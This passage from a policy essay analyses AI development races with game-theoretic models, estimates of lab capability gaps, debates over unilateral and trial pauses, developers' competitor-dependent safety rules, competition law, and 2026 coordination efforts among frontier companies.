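In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams. With three, each team chooses a safety level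 of one third, and the chance is 67%. If one of the three leaves, it falls to 50%, and halving the enmity between the remaining two lowers it to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled teams that know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take fewer precautions to make up for their weakness. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so *s* equals the gap between it and the second team divided by *e*. A team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. For two teams, again with *μ* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 67% in both cases, compared with 50% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

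Armstrong and colleagues concluded that ignorance of capabilities is always safest, and called this the curse of too much information. In a later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the effect depends on how close the rivals are. They may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but start cutting corners if they learn that they are close. Publishing capabilities might therefore calm a race when the lead is wide and make it worse when the lead is narrow.

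In the 2013 model, adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The model supports the guess that rivals take more care after a competitor leaves, but it can't show whether a particular developer's departure would be dangerous. All the teams have the same values and the same enmity, and their precautions differ only because of their positions in the race, so there is no conscientious team that could leave the field to careless ones. The teams also choose their precautions only once, so none can pause to see what the others do.

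### Models and an experiment from 2025 and 2026

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, the more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go to speed. When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how a company can sincerely warn about AI while building it.

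The same model gives some reason to think that rivals would respond if one developer slowed down. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, competitors should slow down too if the developer makes a convincing commitment to go slower. A pause that the company can cancel at any board meeting is not a convincing commitment.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to directly answering what would happen if one developer stopped. In the paper's model, three equal laboratories each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, because finishing early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. Within 18 months, this speed takes them from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe.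 Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project as illustrations, not estimates.

If one laboratory in the model cuts its capability research to almost nothing, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule held all three to the same low level, the risk would fall to 6%, so one laboratory acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would. Most of the fall to 57% doesn't depend on the rivals. Each laboratory causes a third of the danger, and by Gan's formula the risk would drop to about 61% even if the other two changed nothing.

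The rivals could also react by speeding up. When one company slows down slightly, the others slow too if the prize is large compared with what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is small. With three companies, the others slow only if the prize is more than three times that worth, and with four, more than eight times. They slow because their improved chances of winning give them more to lose in a catastrophe, and this matters more when the prize is larger.

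Favaro and Clark write that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less", which fairly describes Gan's result, while "would accomplish little" is too strong. But Gan assumes that all laboratories are equally careful, so the result doesn't address the main worry of a developer that thinks its rivals are reckless.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, they cannot both keep racing, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. In between, it is stable for both firms to race or for both to hold back, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

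One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples falls in this middle range. The leader slows until its rival catches up, finds that the rival keeps racing, and starts racing again. Its expected profits are 0.3396 in the model's units, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. The numbers were chosen for illustration, so a real failed attempt might cost far more, but losing a lead doesn't have to be ruinous.

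Even when pacing works in this model, the two firms slow down only after the trailing one has raced to catch up. So if a real developer paused and its rivals kept going for the next few months, that would be weak evidence that they would never follow. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices.

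Two papers ask whether racing is in a competitor's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two states that choose whether to race or pause. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and how uncertain it is. The paper argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not always the best response to what the other side does, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that says it keeps racing because its rivals do is partly causing them to race.

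A little evidence comes from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This suggests that if a leader stopped, its pursuers might become less inclined to develop unsafely once they were no longer behind. But developers may respond differently, because unlike the players, they answer to investors, staff and governments.

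None of this work quantifies the chance that real developers would follow one that stopped. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI gave up nothing by endorsing Amodei's call. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to join a verified pause is stronger evidence, and it matters most to Anthropic's competitors. When OpenAI decides whether to stop, it can't put the chance that Anthropic would follow at zero without implying that Anthropic is insincere, although Anthropic might also wait for Google and xAI.

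### How far ahead the leading developers are

The leading American companies appear to be very close together. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. This is one pseudonymous writer's forecast, and outsiders have trouble checking such forecasts because the companies don't release their strongest models. If three companies are roughly level, each has about a one-in-three chance of being first. In the invented example, stopping would then be the safer choice if the chance that the others would follow was above 3%, rather than 18%.

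Researchers know more about the gap between the American companies and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the gap at about three months in October 2025 and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

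The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

People disagree about where the gap between Chinese and American AI models is heading. China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, put the difference in performance at around 3% in October, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). The two reports contradict each other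 less than they seem to, because a 3% difference in test scores could take one month or nine to close, depending on how hard the last few points are.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. A company with a fraction of Anthropic's computing power can apparently stay within about half a year of the frontier.

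It is less clear that such a company could take over the frontier. Followers can learn from a leader's published results and distil its models, and they would lose both kinds of help if the leader stopped. The measured lag is the time followers need to match what a leader has already achieved, and going further might take them much longer. On the other hand, there are many followers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China, so the failure of any one Chinese developer would change little.

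These gaps make a single American company highly replaceable, at least in speed. If it stopped, another American company would probably reach its present level within weeks. If all the American companies stopped together, Chinese developers would need roughly four to ten months to reach that level, and would then have to advance without American developers to follow.

### Scott Alexander's two plans

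Even a short lead might be worth having if a careful developer used it well. This idea underlies *Against SURA*, an October 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in AI safety. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and Alexander uses it for the view that worried companies must stop, and their worried employees must quit, whether or not anyone else does.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises the alternative as two plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C covers everything else. Alexander thinks Plan A is the best plan but will probably fail, and that many of the good futures will come from Plan C. Some things that help Plan A damage Plan C. Alexander thinks SURA damages Plan C because it removes the careful companies before they matter most, and he doubts that it helps Plan A.

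*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes how Plan C would go. The careful companies race now and widen their lead over the careless ones as much as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the careless companies catch up. In a reply to Buterin, partly reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander stressed that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and that a pause among the careful companies is only his second. He accepted that they might fail to arrange it.

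Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that monitoring and delays cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders paused today, Decker expects that the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would then take more risks. Similarly, in the public-information case in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, which makes waiting seem low-risk.

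A longer lead would give a developer more time to improve safety. By a rough calculation from Gan's invented numbers, moving all capability research into safety would reduce the remaining danger by about 17% after one month and about 81% after nine, not counting the danger of running existing models in the meantime. The careful companies would have a lead of about nine months if all their serious competitors were Chinese. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, in which case Plan C would achieve little unless the other American companies joined the pause.

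Plan C also requires good timing. In Gan's example, the second half of the rise in capability happens in the last 3 of the 18 months and carries three quarters of the danger. A company that recognised the critical moment a month late would already be well into the most dangerous part, and one that stopped a month early would use up its whole lead before the lead was most useful.

A careful developer that pulls ahead also brings the dangerous moment closer for everybody, and anyone who copies its methods saves time too. Mowshowitz lists the claim that racing uses up valuable time among the main arguments for SURA. Suppose, in another invented case, that five years of racing bring the dangerous moment forward by a year and give the careful company a one-month lead. The world then has eleven months less for safety research than it would have had without racing. Plan C works only if the leader's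 last month is worth more than those eleven, which is possible if safety research goes much better with the most advanced models.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is unlikely enough that a fallback is needed, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the two plans conflict less than Alexander believes, and that moderate forms of SURA probably help even Plan C, though he is unsure. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander's argument works only against a developer leaving the race for good, not against a pause that ends if nobody follows. Vitalik's objection is mostly moral, but he also predicts that Plan C would lead to an ordinary race, because people in many companies and countries believe they are the good ones and might all follow it.

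### Whether a careful developer improves its rivals or speeds them up

A developer that stays affects its rivals as well as its own models. If it makes them more careful, their risk would rise if it left, and the 12% in the example should be 15% or more. If it mainly makes them faster, the figure should be lower. Amodei claims that Anthropic's "race to the top" works through more than recruitment. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. He says customers and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on competitors, and that people underestimate these effects because nobody plans them.

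Some evidence supports the claim. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks soon after Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed, called for independent outside auditors or evaluators. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

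The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic's example led other companies to write safety policies. The British government was also asking the leading companies for such policies in autumn 2023, so they might have written them anyway. If timing is evidence of influence, it also suggests that Anthropic weakened its rivals' policies. In October 2024 Anthropic added an exception for cases where competitors lack equivalent safeguards, and within about six months Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published comparable clauses. Either they copied the loophole too, or companies under the same pressure tend to write the same things. Amodei could strengthen his case by naming the practices that candidates mentioned to the companies they turned down, and when those companies adopted them.

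Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without its safety-minded companies, but those companies have clearly added competition. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about powerful AI in the wrong hands. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public four months later. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also in the name of safety, and Karpf thought it was winning the race by September 2026. Even Amodei concedes that a leader speeds up the others. In Gan's model, adding a third laboratory raises the share of computing power that each puts into capability research from 11% to 50%, and the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The real effect is probably smaller, because many of the same researchers would otherwise have done similar work at Google or OpenAI.

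Better safety practice can make a race faster. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every laboratory uses for safety from 5% to 25% leads them to put 75% into capability research instead of 50%, because each step forward is less dangerous. The risk still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to about 4% if the laboratories also had a common limit on speed.

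## Looking for options between full speed and stopping for good

A developer may be right that its rivals would carry on without it and that leaving the race would make things worse, but still have a poor defence, because it has choices besides racing and leaving. It could delay one training run, wait a few months before using each new model in its own research, stop for a trial period, or sign an agreement that takes effect once enough rivals have signed. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to do such things "capability restraint". He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he thinks that developing advanced AI safely requires this ability as well as better safety methods and better measurement of risk.

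Whether one of these options beats racing depends mostly on how rivals would respond. Game theory can show how likely a good response has to be for the option to be better than racing, but it can't predict how rivals will respond.

### How likely rivals must be to follow

This table shows invented payoffs for one of two equal developers. Each payoff covers everything the developer cares about, including its profits and the danger to the world.

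| | Both hold back | Both race | It holds back alone | It races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The two games differ only in the last column. Racing alone is the developer's best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the assurance game.

Suppose the two developers must choose at the same moment, and each puts the chance that the other will hold back at *p*. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, since it is worth nothing if the other races. In the assurance game, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any value of *p*, so racing is always better.

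Two developers that sincerely want a joint pause will therefore race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back. So a company's decision to keep racing is weak evidence about whether it would prefer a joint pause.

Real developers, though, decide again every few weeks and can see much of what the others do, rather than choosing once and at the same moment. Suppose one of them stops for good in full view of its rival, and that otherwise both would have kept racing and earned 2 each. If the rival follows with probability *q*, stopping is worth 4*q* on average, so it is at least as good as racing if *q* is at least 1/2.

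A trial stop can be worthwhile even if the rival is much less likely to follow. Suppose the developer stops for three months and starts again if the rival has not followed by then, which leaves it 0.3 worse off than if it had never stopped. If *q* is the chance that the rival follows, the trial is worth 4*q* + 1.7(1 − *q*). That is more than the 2 the developer gets by not stopping if *q* is above 0.3/2.3, or about 13%. In general, if a failed trial leaves the developer *c* worse off, *q* has to be at least *c*/(2 + *c*).

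A loss of 0.3 is reasonable if the payoffs build up evenly over about two years. Earning 0 instead of 2 for three of the 24 months reduces the total by 0.25, and the other 0.05 allows for ground that the developer never makes up. The figure is also fairly pessimistic, since it is 15% of the payoff of 2, while a failed attempt at pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's example cost the leader about 1.5% of its expected profits.

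A trial stop may also be more likely to succeed than a permanent one. A rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences won't follow a competitor that stops for good, because it can earn 5 by racing alone. If the competitor will be back in three months, the rival earns at a rate of 5 until then and 2 afterwards, an average of about 2.4 over the two years. Following would earn it 4. So even a rival that would exploit a permanent stop might join a temporary one, provided it believes that the competitor will start again and that neither could cheat later unnoticed.

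The figure of 13% rests on several assumptions:

- The rival can tell that the pause is real.
- Three months are not enough for the rival to win outright. If the trial fell just before a decisive breakthrough, failure could cost nearly 2, and the developer would again need a chance of about 1/2.
- A pause that the rival joins will last. If such pauses often broke down, so that joining was worth 3 on average instead of 4, the required chance would be 23%.
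- The rival would not have stopped first if the developer had waited.
- There is only one rival. If three had to follow and each decided independently, each would have to be about 51% likely to do so, compared with 79% for a permanent stop. In practice they would probably influence one another, since each new member makes it safer for the next to join.

The payoffs are also the developer's own, and the public may value the outcomes differently. In the earlier invented risk example, a stop by everyone cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1%. If a failed trial raised that chance by 0.2 percentage points, the trial would make the world safer whenever its chance of success was above about 2%. A company that wants at least a 13% chance of success before it runs a trial might refuse one that the public would want.

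### Irving's limited pause

Irving proposed a trial of this kind in November. Under his plan, a frontier developer announces that it has stopped capabilities research, and resumes training if others do not pause in response. Its researchers move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It then offers to work with other companies and countries on a stronger definition that more of them could adopt.

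Such a company would still have products to sell. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary debate on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about a pause in both the United States and China. Both countries would slow the training of new models but could keep running the ones people already use.

Irving leaves open whether the company stops only its frontier training runs or its smaller capability experiments as well. The choice seems to matter a lot. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project modeled AI progress and estimated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. In the same model, waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research, throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full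 automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and cover even small improvements to a model. But the estimates suggest that a developer could slow down appreciably without cancelling any training runs or product launches, and that a trial pause limited to frontier training would do little by itself and would have to work by persuading others.

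Irving also disputes the idea that a conditional promise is easier to get from a company than a pause. The argument for that idea is that a company willing to stop regardless would surely be willing to stop if its rivals did. But to keep a promise to stop if its rivals stop, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about them and on reasoning about what they will do next. Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. Suppose OpenAI announced that it had stopped frontier training but kept running small experiments. Anthropic's managers would have to decide whether that counted as stopping, and every commercial pressure would push them to decide that it did not.

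Irving's plan only partly avoids this difficulty, because someone must still decide at the end of the trial whether the company's rivals have followed. By then, however, the company has already stopped, so doubt about its rivals can shorten the pause but not prevent it. The company could make the decision harder to fudge by announcing in advance which rivals it was waiting for, what they would have to stop, and who would check.

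The best reply to Irving is that the leading company could lose first place during a three-month trial. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Commenting on the post, Roger Dearnaley argues that a company will see stopping alone as a bad bet if it thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), AI policy writer Anton Leicht similarly calls it a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position.

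Dearnaley's figures are a much stronger argument against leaving the race than against a trial, because a company that falls from first place to a close second still has some chance of finishing first. The company could also shorten the trial to protect its lead. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", which implies that rivals would notice one. But six weeks may be too short for a rival's board to decide on a pause and carry it out, so shortening the trial also makes it less likely to succeed.

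Another objection is that the trial would come too early, using up on weaker models some of the lead that Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants to save for the last moment. Yet his plan also ends in a mutual pause among those companies, and if they had never tried one, they would have to work out the terms during the most dangerous weeks. An early trial would show them whether a pause could work, at a time when failure would do less harm.

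Decker predicts that trailing companies would catch up if the leaders paused. This is plausible for a long pause, but a three-month pause would give followers only three months to catch up. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his essay, though he says his views are independent of the company.

Some people worry that research would never restart after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably bring on a long slump. KatjaGrace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks the risk of a very long stop is low. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. Whoever is right about a worldwide pause, there is little danger of this when one company stops for three months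 and its competitors keep spending.

The suspicion that a pause might be fake is harder to answer. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replies that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. A rival deciding whether to risk its own position would probably also want confirmation from an embedded evaluator.

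### Promises that depend on competitors

Several developers already have rules that depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's are in an appendix to its current Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's are in its 2018 charter and its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Rule | When it applies | What the developer may or must do |
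|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Must at least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
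| Anthropic, when a competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| OpenAI's charter | A safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first | Must stop competing and start helping |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements |
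| Google DeepMind's framework | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | May decide not to adopt its own |

The last two rules let a developer do less when its competitors are careless. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that lowering them does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The Google DeepMind passage sets no such conditions, so its rule is the easiest of these to use as an excuse.

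The rule in OpenAI's charter, which covers helping a rival that is close to building AGI, is the most generous. The charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By that standard, a company that expects a careful rival to build AGI in 2027 or 2028 should already be offering to help. But OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious and share its values, and a company can nearly always find fault with a competitor's values.

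Anthropic has gone furthest in promising to delay. Its first two rules apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that probably results from automated research. The rule for when Anthropic leads resembles Alexander's plan, since the company would use up its lead to work on safety at a late stage. If its lead is less than a month, as CA23 expects, the rule might never apply or might require only a few weeks' delay. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models that its competitors had not released. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a rule applies and will have to use its judgement.

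The rule for careful competitors has a different weakness. If every frontier developer adopted it, they would have to stay careful if they were all careful already, but if they were all careless, they could stay that way without breaking their promises. These are the two stable outcomes of the assurance game, and the rule does nothing to move developers from the worse one to the better one. Because the rule requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors, one reckless company anywhere in the world would also release all the others from their obligations.

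None of the six rules requires a developer to pause because another has paused. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic expected to pause if other frontier developers verifiably did. When the company revised its policy a month later, it did not add this to the list of commitments, but it kept a more general statement that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

A better promise would name the rivals, the minimum number that must join, the date and the means of checking. Anthropic could promise to run no frontier training for three months from 1 March, on condition that at least two of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI sign the same promise by then and admit evaluators. No company that signed would have to hold back alone, so none would get the payoff of 0. If too few signed, the agreement would lapse and everyone would still get 2. If enough signed, companies outside the agreement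 could still race while the members held back, so the minimum number would have to be high enough for the members to be better off even if outsiders raced.

This also answers much of Irving's objection, because the evaluators, not the company's own managers, would settle the ambiguous facts. A developer that would really prefer a joint pause loses very little by making such an offer, and its best reason for not making one may be legal.

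### What competition law forbids and what it allows

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main American law at issue is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. A private deal between AI companies to train fewer models, or to release them later, could look like a limit on output. The companies would risk criminal prosecution, and customers could sue them for three times what the customers lost.

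A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and held that people who believe this should take their case to Congress. AI companies that defended a slowdown agreement on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They might try to distinguish their case by showing that the agreement made their products better, not just scarcer.

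European law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. An agreement to slow AI would hold back a danger rather than a safeguard, but the case shows that competitors can break the law by agreeing on technical development, even without agreeing on prices. European law exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, with exemptions for certain public purposes.

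Any company may still legally pause by itself, and a rival that sees this may independently decide to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to prove an agreement. A trial pause is therefore legally safer than a private deal, as long as the companies don't settle the terms between themselves.

A public offer to stop if others stop falls somewhere between the two. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its main rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had explained on a call with investors how the company's prices would depend on what the rival did. Regulators might well not object to a promise about AI safety, which is very different from one about coupon prices. But a cautious lawyer would probably rather see a company pause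 first than announce that it will pause if Google does, which is another reason to favour Irving's plan.

Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers. Competitors can usually also share safety research and write safety standards through open bodies, because courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The legal risk grows when they use a standard to keep out smaller companies or to hide an agreement on release dates.

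A developer that wants to go further can ask for permission. The Department of Justice has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, which gives participants a legal defence against competition lawsuits. Congress could also pass an exemption. A company that blames competition law should therefore be able to say what agreement it wanted, whom it asked and what answer it received. Competition law is a good reason not to sign a private pact, but it doesn't explain why a company hasn't tried pausing on its own.

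### Attempts at coordination in 2026

In June, Anthropic called on developers to establish a way to slow or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026). The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

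John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly because it helped create common knowledge, in which everyone knows that the others see the need and knows that the others know it too. Developers in an assurance game need such knowledge. But the signatories promised nothing on behalf of their companies and asked the government to act. Schulman added that he would like the companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

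Amodei's September essay went further. It set out the three steps and committed Anthropic to the first, embedded evaluators. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that people can now learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

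The second step, coordination among democratic countries, might not provide that much time. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or Chinese projects will overtake them. He later estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The second step could therefore provide about a year at most unless the lead grew, and getting two years would depend on the third step, an agreement with China.

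Amodei published at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the former xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., though Hassabis added that the details still needed work. In principle, the leaders of four frontier companies had now told one another that they would prefer to slow down, but nobody had named a speed, a date or a condition. Two months later, Leicht wrote that no one knew what pacing meant or how to do it, which lets supporters claim benefits it might not bring and opponents attack proposals nobody has made.

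Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most frontier developers depend on, had disagreed two days before the essay appeared, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

The government did not take up the invitation either. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In November he said that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, but later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The government can hold AI companies back when it wants to. Parekh recalls that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Those actions affected sales of particular models, but a common limit on the pace of research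 would need much broader political support.

David Sacks, who later criticised Anthropic's regulatory proposals, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace the frontier without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. He was right that each company could act alone, for instance by pausing, and Anthropic's delay in November was a small step of that kind. But he offered no protection from competition law, so the companies could not safely have made a joint agreement.

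Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and Parekh summed up the official response as "Washington and Beijing pass". The two governments did make some progress towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised the White House for this in his second essay. A hotline does not slow anyone down, but governments are unlikely to agree on the speed of research if they can't agree to tell each other about accidents.

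The first detailed exchange between two of the rivals began on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word, or piece of a word, is on average as hard as choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower number means better prediction.

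Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so developers could obey the limit and keep racing.

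If Kaplan is right, perplexity is a poor basis for an agreement, but the exchange was still an improvement on September. One company proposed a number that others could check, and another gave its own figures and explained its objections to the measure. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. That is harder to disguise as another kind of progress, but it requires inspectors to see what each company's computers are doing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered to stop at any particular level while the discussion continued.

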